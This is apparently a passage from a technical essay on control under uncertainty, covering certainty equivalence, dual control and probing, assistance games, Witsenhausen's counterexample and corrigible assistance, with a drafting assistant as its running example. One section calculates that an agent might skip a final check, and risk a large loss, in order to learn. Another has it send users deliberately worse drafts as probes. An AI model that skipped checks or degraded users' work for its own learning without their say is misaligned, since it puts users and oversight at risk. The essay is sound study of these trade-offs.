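The simplest version for an uncertain reward is the earlier example with loss (u − θ)², where the expected loss is (u − m)² + P and the best setting is u = m. The remaining P is a cost the agent can't avoid. If θ is constant, the formula for P from the last section gives a total expected loss over a period T of

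σ² ln(1 + P₀T/σ²)

With P₀ = 1 and σ = 2, this loss comes to about 2.8 over 4 units of time and 13 over 100 units. An assistant that never updated its first guess would lose 4 and 100 over the same periods. The filter therefore prevents most of the loss over a long period, and the controller only has to copy the filter's output.

A designer can also calculate the value of a better signal before the agent acts. In the earlier example of a wandering θ, a second signal lowered the long-run variance from 0.5 to 0.39. Under squared loss, the second signal is therefore worth 0.11 per unit of time, whatever the ratings turn out to be. The designer can compare this value with the cost of collecting the signal.

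This argument depends heavily on squared loss. In the earlier case of a user equally likely to have θ = 1 or θ = −1, squared loss favours the compromise u = 0, which has an expected loss of 1, over committing to u = 1, which has an expected loss of 2. Suppose instead that the user rejects any draft whose setting is more than 0.5 away from what she wants. She would reject the compromise every time, but a committed draft only half the time. The filter's output is the same in both cases, but the second controller needs the probability of each goal, not just the mean.

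### How far the theorem extends

The noise need not be Gaussian. Georgiou and Lindquist prove that with quadratic costs the same gain L remains optimal for a wide range of noise, including noise with sudden jumps, provided that the conditional mean replaces the Kalman estimate and the resulting loop is well-posed. In one of their examples, the hidden quantity shifts once, up or down by 1, at an unknown time. The right filter is then nonlinear, and its variance depends on the data. The proof allows this as long as the actions can't influence the variance. But Georgiou and Lindquist could not verify that the loop in this example is well-posed, so they only conjecture that the control is optimal. Bensoussan and Yam likewise extend separation to linear systems with quadratic costs and a non-Gaussian prior.

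*A Separation Principle for Conditional Mean-Field Type Linear Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (Guo and Wang, December 2025) extends the theorem to systems that switch between regimes, such as rising and falling markets. The controller sees the current regime but gets only a noisy view of the state, and the dynamics and costs also depend on averages over everything but the regime. The filter's variance depends on the whole history of regimes, but the actions don't affect that history, so estimation and control still separate. To avoid the circularity, Guo and Wang split both the state and the signal into a part that the control doesn't affect and a part that it drives, much as with x₀ and Y₀ above.

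Blom (2026), in *Separation principle for stochastic control of continuous-time Markov jump linear systems*, claims that separation holds even when the regime is hidden, including when the regime determines how the system responds to the control. The argument relies on the control having no influence on the estimate of the regime, but the filter equation in the same paper contains the control. To see why it must, suppose an action u moves the state up in one regime and down in the other, and the agent can see the state but not the regime. If it sets u = 0, it learns nothing about the regime, and the larger u is, the faster it learns. The general claim is therefore doubtful, and an agent that doesn't know how a user will respond to its actions can't rely on it.

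### An investor who can only watch

Even when actions have no effect on learning, it can be a mistake to act on the mean alone. The standard example is an investor who is too small to move prices and doesn't know a stock's average return. Let Y be the stock's accumulated return over and above the interest rate:

dY = θ dt + σ dW

Here θ is the stock's unknown average excess return per year, σ is its volatility, and the action u is the fraction of wealth the investor holds in the stock. The investor sees the same Y whatever u is, so the Kalman-Bucy filter applies as before.

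Suppose first that they maximise the expected logarithm of their final wealth. Over a short time dt, investing a fraction u raises the logarithm of wealth by an average of (um − u²σ²/2) dt more than holding cash does. The best fraction is u = m/σ², just as if m were the true θ. The variance P doesn't appear, so certainty equivalence holds.

Most models of cautious investors use power utility, in which final wealth X is worth X^(1−γ)/(1−γ). The number γ measures risk aversion, and the logarithm corresponds to γ = 1. If the investor keeps u fixed for the remaining time T − t, the logarithm of their wealth grows by an amount with

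mean: um(T − t) − u²σ²(T − t)/2

variance: u²[σ²(T − t) + P(T − t)²]

The second part of the variance comes from not knowing θ. It grows with the square of the time left because an error in θ affects every year in the same direction, whereas good and bad years of noise partly cancel. Under power utility, the investor maximises the mean minus (γ − 1)/2 times the variance, which gives

u = m / (γσ² + (γ − 1)P(T − t))

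An investor who can revise u as the estimate changes will do better than one who can't, but the same formula, using the current m and P, gives the optimal fraction to hold today in both cases.

Suppose m = 0.06, σ = 0.2 and P = 0.0025, so the investor expects an excess return of 6 per cent a year, give or take 5 percentage points. Someone who started with no idea of θ would need about 16 years of returns to estimate it that precisely. With ten years to go and γ = 4, the denominator is 0.16 + 0.075 = 0.235, and the investor should hold about 0.26 of their wealth in the stock. Ignoring the uncertainty about θ would raise that share to 0.06/0.16 = 0.375, nearly 50 per cent more.

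Holding 0.26 throughout the ten years is worth as much to this investor as a guaranteed extra return of about 0.77 per cent a year. Holding 0.375 is worth only about 0.60 per cent, so treating the estimate as the truth loses more than a fifth of the benefit. Waiting for better information doesn't help much, because ten more years of watching will reduce the standard deviation of the belief only from 5 points to about 3.9.

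The table shows the fraction for other horizons and levels of risk aversion, with the same m, σ and P. A fraction above 1 means borrowing to buy more stock.

| Years left | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 0.26 |
| 20 | no finite optimum | 1.5 | 0.19 |

For an investor less risk-averse than the logarithmic one, uncertainty about θ is a reason to hold more, because the chance that θ is very high outweighs the chance that it is low. At γ = 0.5 the effect is so strong that the formula breaks down once the horizon reaches 16 years. Real investors rarely tolerate that much risk, but the column shows that uncertainty doesn't always call for caution.

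This pattern agrees with Brennan's *The Role of Learning in Dynamic Portfolio Decisions* (1998). Brennan found that the prospect of learning about the mean return leads investors who are more risk tolerant than the logarithmic investor to hold more of the risky asset, and those who are less risk tolerant to hold less. The logarithmic investor's choice doesn't change. A fall in the price reduces a stockholder's wealth and also lowers their estimate of future returns, so a cautious investor holds less to protect against both happening together. In Brennan's calculations, the effect was significant for an investor with a 20-year horizon.

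Peter Lakner's method also gives exactly the fraction above when θ is Gaussian. The method first finds the best final wealth for each possible history of prices, then works backwards to the trades that produce it. According to *Optimal Investment under Partial Information*, Lakner used it in 1995 to obtain explicit results for logarithmic and power utility when the average return is a random constant. His 1998 paper, *Optimal trading strategy for an investor*, treats average returns that change over time, including ones that revert to a long-run level.

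The investor can still build the filter separately, and trades still don't affect how the error variance P changes over time. But certainty equivalence fails, because the investor's attitude to risk makes the choice of u depend on P and the time left. An agent with a hidden reward parameter is in the same position if its mistakes about θ build up over time and one large loss is worse than several small ones. It can leave the estimation to a filter, but its controller needs the variance of the estimate as well as the mean.

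In *Power Utility Maximization with Expert Opinions at Fixed Arrival Times*, Gabih, Kondakji and Wunderlich (2023) solve a version in which experts also give the investor noisy opinions about the current average return, on dates fixed in advance. They treat the filter's estimate as the state of an ordinary control problem and find the best strategy in closed form. The investor can't learn anything extra by trading but may still have good reason to pay for the experts' opinions, and the solution puts a monetary value on them.

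## The case for planning what to learn

The investor in the last example sees the same prices whatever they buy. The drafting assistant's actions usually affect what it observes, because its user can rate only the drafts it sends. An agent like this can do better than estimate θ and act on the estimate, by working out in advance how much it would learn from each action and accepting a worse result now for a better estimate later.

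The control theorist Alexander Feldbaum set out this problem in 1960. A controller that doesn't fully know the process it controls must both steer the process towards a goal and investigate it so that it can steer better later. Feldbaum called this dual control. A driver in an unfamiliar car does the same when she tests the brakes on an empty road, which slows the trip but makes the rest of it safer. Control theorists use the word "probe" for an action that an agent takes partly to learn from the result, and "caution" for doing less because the agent is unsure of the effect.

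Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish dual control from ordinary adaptive control, which updates its estimates from past observations but does not account for future ones. They treat dual control as the idea that machine-learning researchers later named Bayesian reinforcement learning.

### A signal that depends on the action

One of the simplest signals with a dual effect comes from Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*:

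y = θu + e

Here e is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the agent chooses a new u in each round. The model fits the drafting assistant if the user compares every draft with a standard version. The standard version is u = 0, quicker drafts have positive values, more careful drafts have negative values, and θ is the setting she wants. If her loss is (u − θ)², a draft improves on the standard version by θ² − (u − θ)², which equals 2θu − u². The assistant knows u, so it can add u² to the comparison she reports and halve the result, which leaves θu plus noise. If it sends her the standard version, u = 0 and her comparison is only noise.

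Bayes' rule gives the new variance and mean, marked with primes:

P′ = P / (1 + Pu²)

m′ = m + (Pu / (1 + Pu²)) (y − um)

Each rating adds u² to the precision, so 1/P′ = 1/P + u². The signal in the earlier sections added a fixed amount of precision per unit of time, but here a draft twice as far from the standard version is four times as informative. The assistant learns as much from a quick draft as from a careful one at the same distance.

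### Two drafts

Suppose the assistant has two drafts to write and starts with m = 0 and P = 4. When it writes the second, it has no later draft to learn for, so it should set u = m′, which has an expected loss of P′. The expected loss on the first is u² + 4. The total is therefore

4 + u² + 4/(1 + 4u²)

Under certainty equivalence, the agent picks u = 0 for the first draft, because m = 0. The user's comparison then carries no information, the second draft is the same as the first, and the total expected loss is 8. The total is smallest when its derivative with respect to u² is zero, which gives (1 + 4u²)² = 16, so u² = 3/4 and u is about ±0.87. The expected loss on the first draft rises from 4 to 4.75, but on the second it falls from 4 to 1, for a total of 5.75.

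For other values of P, with m still at zero, the total loss is P + u² + P/(1 + Pu²). A small probe adds u² to the loss on the first draft and lowers the loss on the second by about P²u², so it reduces the total only if P is greater than 1. Above that threshold, the best probe has u² = 1 − 1/P, which always brings the variance down to exactly 1 and makes the total loss (P − 1)²/P lower than under certainty equivalence.

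| Starting variance P | Best size of u | Total loss with u = 0 | Total loss with the best u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 8 | 5.75 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 18 | 10.89 |

The threshold also depends on the noise and on how often the agent will use what it learns. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the user rates only the first draft, with N more to follow, the threshold becomes σ/√N. With σ = 1 and 100 later drafts, probing is worthwhile once P exceeds 0.1.

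Starting at m = 0 is the worst case for certainty equivalence, because it leads to u = 0, the one action that gives no information. If m = 1 and P = 4, certainty equivalence gives u = 1, which cuts the variance to 0.8, and the total loss over two drafts is 4.8. The best choice is u ≈ 1.33, with a total loss of about 4.6. Ignoring the dual effect therefore raises the total loss by 2.25 when m = 0 but by only about 0.2 when m = 1. An agent may not need to probe much if its ordinary work is informative.

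### When certainty equivalence survives

Bar-Shalom and Tse gave the dual effect its standard definition in 1974. The control has no dual effect of order r if the r-th central moment of the agent's estimation error, given the data so far, never depends on past actions. Their "if and only if" theorem about certainty equivalence uses the case r = 2, which concerns the variance.

The "if" half rests on the same reasoning as the separation proof. Derpich and Yüksel corrected the "only if" half, which seems natural because an optimal controller that could reduce its uncertainty would presumably do so. Suppose the way the assistant writes its last draft affects how informative the user's final rating is. Its action then has a dual effect, but certainty equivalence still holds because the rating arrives after the assistant's last decision. Derpich and Yüksel replaced the condition with a weaker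 one that requires the error to be independent of the controls only within a restricted class of policies, which is still enough to guarantee certainty equivalence.

Wang and colleagues approach the question through future costs instead of the variance. Let J(m, P) be the expected cost from the next round onwards. In each round, the agent minimises its immediate expected loss plus the average of J over the beliefs it might hold next. An action that lowers the variance by η also moves the mean by a random amount with variance η. Under mild conditions, Wang and colleagues prove that the average of J is the same for every action exactly when

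∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m²

This is the heat equation from physics, with P in place of time. The left side measures what the agent gains from a lower variance, and the right side measures what it loses because its mean has become harder to predict. If the two sides are equal everywhere, actions still change P, but the agent gains nothing from changing it. Certainty equivalence is then optimal for the round, provided that it also minimises the immediate loss.

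Wang and colleagues illustrate this with J = m² + λP. Lowering the variance by η reduces the second term by λη and raises the expected value of the first by η. These changes cancel if λ = 1. Probing is worthwhile if λ is greater than 1, but the agent would do best to avoid information if λ is less than 1. In the two-draft example, J is P, so the left side of the equation is 1, the right side is 0, and probing has a benefit to weigh against its drawbacks.

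The balanced case has a simple interpretation because m² + P is the expected value of θ². Suppose the second draft must be the standard version, whatever the assistant learns. Its loss will be θ², and learning about θ changes the assistant's forecast of that loss without reducing it, so the assistant should write the first draft at u = m. Wang and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of functions, every balanced J is the average, over the current belief, of the cost the agent would face if it knew θ. Certainty equivalence therefore still holds despite a dual effect when knowing θ would not reduce the future cost.

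An agent that still has choices to make will rarely meet this condition. With the loss (u − θ)², an agent that knew θ would have no future loss, so a balanced J would have to be zero everywhere. But the true J is at least P, since the next round alone adds that much expected loss. Certainty equivalence can still be right for particular beliefs, such as m = 0 and P below 1, where information would reduce future loss by less than the extra loss from acquiring it.

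Wang and colleagues prove their result for one round at a time and allow J to be any suitable function, including one that no real problem would produce, such as one with λ below 1. An agent that plans optimally can always ignore what it has learned, so information can't make it worse off on average. But designers often have to approximate J, and a poor approximation could lead an agent to avoid informative actions for no good reason.

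### How caution can stop an agent learning

Under the loss (u − θ)², uncertainty adds P to the cost but doesn't change the best immediate action. This is different when the unknown quantity sets how strongly an action works. Klenske and Hennig consider a controller that tries to bring a quantity x to zero in a system where

x′ = ax + bu + noise

and the strength b is unknown. For the drafting assistant, x could be the gap between a document's tone and the tone the user wants, and b the effect of one round of edits. Take a = 1, and let the cost be x′² + Uu², where U is the price of effort. If the belief about b has mean m and variance P, certainty equivalence and the cautious rule give

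certainty equivalence: u = −mx / (U + m²)

caution: u = −mx / (U + m² + P)

The cautious rule minimises the expected cost of the next step, and the extra P in the denominator makes its action smaller. With U = 1, m = 1, x = 4 and P = 6, certainty equivalence gives an action of −2 and the cautious rule gives −0.5. If the noise has variance 1, the larger action cuts the variance of the belief from 6 to 0.24, but the smaller one cuts it only to 2.4. With P = 98, the cautious action shrinks to −0.04, and the variance falls only to about 85. A very uncertain controller therefore acts too weakly to learn much, so it stays uncertain. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon.

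Klenske and Hennig point out that the cautious rule is optimal when only one step remains, but fails over a longer horizon because it ignores what the next observation could be worth. They simulated the same kind of system with two steps to go and averaged the cost over many possible values of b. The average cost was lowest on either side of u = 0, much as in the two-draft example. Certainty equivalence learns a good deal in this system, but only because its overconfident actions happen to be large.

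### An unknown that multiplies the action

Not every unknown in a system creates a dual effect. Fefferman, Guillén Pegueroles and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Control with Learning on the Fly*, were interested in how pilots learn to fly a badly damaged aeroplane in time to land it. In their simplified version, a particle drifts at an unknown constant rate a, and the controller adds a push u:

dq = (a + u) dt + dW

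As in the separation proof, the controller can subtract the effect of its own actions from the signal. For a quadratic cost and a Gaussian prior, they prove that the best rule is the one for a known a, with a replaced by its posterior mean. Gurevich, Goswami and colleagues (2022) extend this result to several dimensions and noisy measurements of position in a sequel also titled *Optimal Control with Learning on the Fly*. The action doesn't appear in their equation for the error covariance, so probing doesn't help the controller.

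In the problem that Cohen and colleagues study, the unknown λ multiplies a known function of the action instead. They call this separable drift uncertainty. In its simplest form,

dY = λu dt + σ dW

When u = 0, Y is pure noise. To turn this into a problem that the agent can plan on, Cohen and colleagues add two running totals to the state:

Z = ∫ (u/σ²) dY

I = ∫ (u²/σ²) dt

The belief about λ is then proportional to the prior multiplied by exp(λZ − λ²I/2). This exponential factor has the same form as the one for a constant drift, with I in place of t/σ². The total I measures how far learning has progressed, growing faster when the agent acts strongly and not at all when it does nothing. The formula holds for any prior on a bounded range, as well as for a Gaussian one. The agent can now plan using Y, Z, I and the time, all of which it knows.

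Cohen and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that tries to stay at the centre of a wind tunnel. The robot observes its position Y but not the wind or the efficacy λ of its motor, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Over one unit of time it pays 2Y² for being off centre and 2u² for using the motor, plus a final penalty of 5Y². They compared three controllers:

- The naive controller assumes λ = 0.5 throughout.
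- The certainty-equivalent controller uses the current mean of the belief as if it were λ.
- The adaptive controller minimises expected cost over the whole belief, including the effect of its actions on later beliefs.

From the starting belief, the adaptive controller had the lowest expected cost, but the differences were small. They were larger in other situations, such as when the robot was one unit off centre a tenth of the way through. There, both controllers that updated their estimates did better than the naive one, and the adaptive controller did substantially better than the certainty-equivalent one at some levels of uncertainty. Planning what to learn was therefore worth much more from some beliefs than from others. Cohen and colleagues also say that costs rise with the variance of the belief, which they take to illustrate that separation fails. This is weaker evidence, because costs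 also rise with the variance in the classical linear problem, where separation holds.

### When no rule is the best one

Even after this reformulation, the usual class of controls, those that depend only on the observed signal, may not contain an optimal one. Beneš, Karatzas and Rishel, who call these strict-sense controls, found in 1991 that none is optimal for a special case of the same problem, with a penalty of Y² over an infinite horizon. They did find an optimal control in a wider class, whose members may also use information beyond the signal.

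Cox and colleagues report that the lowest possible cost is the same for both classes. A strict-sense control can therefore come as close to that cost as the designer likes, but it can never reach it because of the feedback loop between signal and action. Under the optimal rule, the equation for Y has no strong solution, meaning no solution in which λ and the noise determine the path of the signal.

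Cohen and colleagues doubt that the wider class is a good model of a controller. Its definition requires the observations to be independent of λ, although the controller is supposed to learn λ from them. They prefer to allow only rules that depend on the signal and to accept a cost within any chosen margin of the best. If the agent may change its action only at fixed times, an optimal rule does exist, and its cost approaches the lower limit as the intervals shrink. The missing optimum is therefore a minor problem for software, which acts in steps.

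### Noise that depends on where the agent goes

An action can also affect learning by taking the agent somewhere its signal is more or less reliable. In the earlier example from Corva, the noise has variance 1 if the agent stays and 5 if it moves two units away. The agent's belief has variance 2 just before the observation in either case, so the Kalman gain is 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3 if it stays and 2/(2 + 5) = 2/7 if it moves. The observation then lowers the belief's variance to 0.67 if the agent stays and 1.43 if it moves.

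In the assistant's case, x might measure how far a document departs from the kind the user knows well. She can judge a familiar memo reliably, but her ratings of an unfamiliar technical report may be close to guesses. If the expected loss on the next draft equals the remaining variance, working on the memo first lowers that loss by about 0.76. The assistant learns more here by staying close to what the user knows, unlike in the two-draft example, where it learned more by departing from the standard version.

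Corva's calculation uses an approximate filter, which evaluates the noise at the predicted position. When the noise depends on the hidden state, the exact belief is no longer Gaussian, so the gains apply to the approximate filter.

Corva connects the example to active inference, a theory in which agents choose actions partly for the information they expect to gain. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries had proved that in linear systems with fixed Gaussian noise and additive controls, the expected information gain is the same for every action, so the agent has no incentive to explore. Corva identifies this as the Bar-Shalom and Tse condition and shows that state-dependent noise is enough to restore the incentive.

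### Probing what a person wants

When the hidden parameter describes someone's preferences, a probe means giving her something other than the agent's best guess to see how she reacts. In the two-draft example, she gets a first draft that is worse on average than the standard version and a second that is much better. Both drafts count toward the same total, and the gain from the second outweighs the loss from the first. If her ratings improved only other people's drafts, an agent using the same calculation would make her worse off for their benefit.

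The best probe can also be extreme. Suppose again that the user rates only the first draft and 100 more follow, with m = 0, P = 4 and unit noise. The best first setting is about 3.1 in either direction, which raises the expected loss on that draft from 4 to 13.75 but cuts the total over all the drafts from 404 to 23.75. However, the calculation assumes that the loss is still quadratic and the ratings still follow the model for a draft unlike any the user has seen before, whereas a real user might stop using the assistant.

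Planning to learn can lead an agent to take risks that its current belief alone would not justify. In the earlier example, skipping the final check gained 1 or lost 10, depending on the sign of θ. When the agent was less sure of θ, skipping had an expected value of about −0.75, so it kept the check. Suppose now that skipping once would reveal the sign of θ, and that the agent has one more job to do. There is a 0.84 probability that it will learn it can safely skip the next check too, gaining another 1. This adds 0.84 to the expected value of skipping now and makes the total slightly positive, so the agent skips the check and accepts a 16 per cent chance of losing 10. If it could ask the user instead, it could get the same information without risking that loss.

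Probing can't remove every bias in the signal either. If the compliments in quick drafts raise the ratings by cu, larger probes measure θ + c more precisely but can't separate θ from c.

### What exact planning costs

In principle, an agent can solve these problems by dynamic programming, which starts from the last decision and works backwards. It computes the best action for every belief the agent might hold at that point, then uses those results for the decision before. The two-draft example was easy because m was zero. For any other m, the best first action solves

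(u − m)(1 + Pu²)² = P²u

This is a fifth-degree equation in u, and such equations have no general solution formula. With three drafts, the agent would have to average the resulting cost over every estimate it might hold after the first rating. Wang and colleagues note that the recursion generally has no closed-form solution even in their model, which has one unknown and no dynamics. Klenske and Hennig meet the same difficulty with two steps and an unknown b. They could estimate the cost by sampling, but in 2015 they knew of no successful sampling-based solution for longer horizons in continuous systems.

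Numerical methods work when the belief is simple. A Gaussian belief about one unknown weight consists of two numbers, m and P, so a grid with 100 values of each has 10,000 points. For five weights, the belief consists of 20 numbers, and an equally fine grid would have 10⁴⁰ points. Cohen and colleagues had only one unknown, but their problem had three state variables as well as time, which already made grid methods unattractive. They instead trained neural networks to approximate the solution, for about 16,000 rounds with 7,500 sample points per round.

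If the unknown enters the drift as something more complicated than a multiplier, a short list of numbers may no longer describe the belief. Cox and colleagues study a case where the agent must plan using the entire probability distribution. They prove that the agent can get arbitrarily close to optimal performance with rules that change the action only at fixed times, but finding such a rule still requires solving an infinite-dimensional problem.

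Designers therefore usually approximate. One method that takes little computation is to add a bonus for actions whose effects are uncertain. In another, Thompson sampling, the agent draws one possible value of the unknown from its belief and acts as if it were true. Klenske and Hennig observe that neither method accounts for how an action will change later beliefs. They argue that this matters most when the agent has a single continuing task and can't return to a known starting point after a failed experiment. An assistant with one long-term user would be in this position.

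Klenske and Hennig revive a method that Tse, Bar-Shalom and Meier developed in 1973, which models how actions affect later beliefs. The controller first plans a path as if its current estimates were correct. Around that path, it builds a quadratic approximation of the future cost, including the cost of the uncertainty that would remain. It then tries different values for its next action, repeating both calculations for each, until it finds the one with the lowest approximate cost. In their simulations, this produced more structured exploration than standard reinforcement-learning methods. However, the controller has to replan the whole future for every candidate action, and its plan is reliable only while the system stays near the path it assumed.

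## The case for learning the objective from a person

In the examples so far, the user's ratings have worked like readings from an instrument. But a person can be much more helpful than an instrument because she knows what she wants. If she also knows that the assistant is learning from her, she can choose what to ask for, correct or praise to help it learn. An assistant that isn't sure what she wants also has a reason to let her stop it.

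### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this situation as a game, now called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. Both players know the prior over θ and observe the state of the world and each other's actions. The robot tries to satisfy the person's desires without adopting them as its own. If she wants coffee, it tries to get her some but doesn't want coffee itself.

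Games with private information are usually very hard to solve. Here θ is the only private information, which lets Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a planning problem for a single agent, an imaginary coordinator who knows only what both players know. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. The person follows the rule, and the coordinator updates the belief about θ from her action, which everyone sees. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, so the weaker kind of separation still holds.

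With ten possible values of θ and five actions for the person, the coordinator chooses among 5¹⁰ rules, nearly ten million, at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Because the person knows θ and everything the robot knows, a planner can work out her best action for each θ separately.

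The robot must also know the person's rule in order to learn from her. After seeing her take action a, it updates its belief b to

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) π(a | θ)

where π(a | θ) is the probability that she takes action a if her parameter is θ. To interpret one action, the robot needs to know how likely that action would have been under every other θ. Engineers can measure a sensor's noise before they design a controller. A person chooses her policy, and her best choice depends on how the robot will respond, which depends on how it interprets her. One team can't finish the filter and leave the controller to another.

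### What two staples mean

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while a robot watches. The robot then works alone and makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose the person makes two staples. If her policy is to make whichever item she values more, the robot learns that θ is below one half, and its estimate is 1/4. If her policy is to make one of each whenever θ lies in the middle third, the robot learns from the same two staples that θ is below one third, and its estimate is 1/6. Once the robot is working alone, it learns nothing more about θ, and the reward is linear in θ, so certainty equivalence holds again and the robot should act as if its estimate were the truth.

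She sometimes does better by making one of each item than by making only the one she values more. If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and lead the robot to make 90 staples, worth 45.9. One of each is worth only 1, but it shows the robot that she is nearly indifferent, so the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. By the same comparison, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

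Standard methods for inferring rewards from behaviour assume that people act as experts who ignore the learner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this with teaching by simulating a person who steered a robot around a grid before the robot had to act alone from a random position. The expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teacher who planned around what the robot would infer visited both rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did significantly better on every measure after teaching.

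These results assume that the two players can agree on their policies in advance, which designers can't arrange with real people. In his thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Hadfield-Menell studies a person who is still learning which option is best and uses her actions purely as messages to the robot. This can be an optimal way to learn, but it can perform arbitrarily badly if the robot doesn't decode the messages the way she encodes them.

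### Why linear-Gaussian assumptions don't help

In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen showed that when two controllers have different information, a linear rule is not always best, even with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.

In his problem, a number x₀ has mean zero and standard deviation 5. The first controller sees x₀ and moves it to x₁, with a penalty of 0.04(x₁ − x₀)². The second controller sees x₁ plus noise with variance 1 and chooses u, with a penalty of (x₁ − u)². If the second controller also knew x₀, the total penalty would be zero, because the first could leave x₀ alone and the second could set u = x₀.

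Without that knowledge, leaving x₀ alone gives a cost of 25/26, or about 0.962, and the best linear rule barely improves on this. The cost is much lower if the first controller rounds, moving every positive x₀ to 4 and every negative x₀ to −4. Noise rarely makes 4 look like a negative number, so the second controller almost always knows x₁ exactly. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) uses this rule in a short proof that the cost can fall below 0.3742. Rounding to more than two levels lowers the cost further. *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) describes a staircase with slightly sloped steps that had the lowest cost known at the time.

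| First controller's rule | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave x₀ alone | 0.962 |
| Best linear rule | 0.960 |
| Round to ±5, as Witsenhausen did | 0.404 |
| Round to about ±4 | 0.365 |
| Staircase found by Kron and colleagues | 0.167 |

Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, worked out exactly when linear rules are optimal. If the penalty for moving x₀ is k² times the square of the distance, linear rules are optimal only when k is above a threshold. Their formula puts the threshold at about 1.98 for a standard deviation of 5, whereas Witsenhausen's example has k = 0.2. Below the threshold, the ratio of x₁ to x₀ under an optimal rule never settles down as x₀ grows. No rule made of finitely many polynomial pieces can behave like this, so no staircase with finitely many steps is optimal.

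Zhu and Başar's problem is easy to turn into an assistance game, though they don't discuss such games. Let x₀ be the user's ideal tone for a document, on a scale from casual to formal, and let x₁ be the tone she asks for. She loses a little by asking for something other than her ideal, and more if the assistant produces a different tone from the one she asked for. The noise represents vague wording. The standard assistance game has no such noise because the robot sees the person's actions exactly. Rounding then means that the user picks one of two house styles instead of describing an exact level of formality.

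Her best request depends on how the assistant will read it. The next table gives the expected cost for two ways of asking and two ways of reading. The linear reading is the Kalman estimate, which is correct if she asks for exactly what she wants.

| | Assistant reads linearly | Assistant rounds to ±4 |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for her exact preference | 0.96 | 9.7 |
| User rounds to ±4 | 1.31 | 0.37 |

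If both the user and the assistant round, the loss falls by more than 60 per cent. If only the user rounds, she gives up some of what she wanted and the assistant gains almost nothing. If only the assistant rounds, the loss is about ten times what it would be if neither did. An engineer who tested the linear filter on users making exact requests would find nothing wrong with it, and might never discover that it is better for both to round.

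As Lu and Li recount, Ho and Chu proved that linear rules remain optimal in teams with "partially nested" information. In such teams, if one member's action affects what another sees, the second also knows whatever the first knew when acting. Assistance games break this condition by design, because the assistant learns from a person's actions without knowing the θ behind them. Grover and Sahai (2010) argue in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* that the core difficulty remains even if the pair has a separate channel for messages.

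Longer chains, such as when an assistant passes a request to another system, bring further complications. Zhu and Başar studied three controllers in a row, allowing only linear signals, and found three local optima. In one, the first controller applies nearly all the control; in another, the last does; and in the third, the first two share it. The best solution jumps from one optimum to another as the starting variance rises past about 21.9 and again past about 28.2, so a small change in initial uncertainty can call for a very different division of labour.

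### What a literal observer can't infer

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows that a robot that ignores teaching can become impossible to correct, even in a very simple task. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. After two blocks, shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

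Let b be the robot's initial probability that she wants A. The robot interprets her literally, assuming that she chooses among good moves as if she were working alone. If she wants A, her only good move is to the side. If she wants B, either move is good, so she goes to the side half the time. When she places a block at the side, the probability of A rises to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

If b = 0.2, then 2b/(1 + b) is only one third, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes B. She can't fix this by placing her own block on top, since that rules out A and makes the robot certain of B. Whenever b is below 1/3, she has no way to get shape A. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because 2b/(1 + b) is already the value for someone who never makes a bad move.

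Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is for the robot to assume that the person anticipates a literal robot. Someone who wants B would then do better to place her block on top, which makes her goal obvious, than at the side, which leaves some chance of a mistake. Only someone who wants A would choose the side, so the robot can treat a block there as a clear signal for A, whatever its prior. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling loses no reward. Checking for such signals takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal.

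The signal is clear only if people choose carefully. Suppose b = 0.2 and the imagined literal robot chooses somewhat randomly, as the method requires. If a one-point advantage makes the person about 150 times as likely to choose an action, a block at the side raises the probability of A to 0.71. If it makes her 2.7 times as likely, the probability reaches only 0.31, and the robot still builds B.

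The remedy also makes the robot wrong more often if she isn't trying to teach. With b = 0.2, a literal robot working with a literal person always builds B, so it is wrong 20 per cent of the time. A robot using the remedy builds A whenever a person who wants B happens to use the side, which makes it wrong 40 per cent of the time. Lazarski and Fisac reply that their robot is more responsive to what people do, whether or not its assumptions are accurate. Someone who sees it build the wrong shape can learn to use the other move, whereas the literal robot builds B whichever move they use. Their evidence comes from calculations for this two-goal task, so we don't yet know how readily people learn such signals.

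### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

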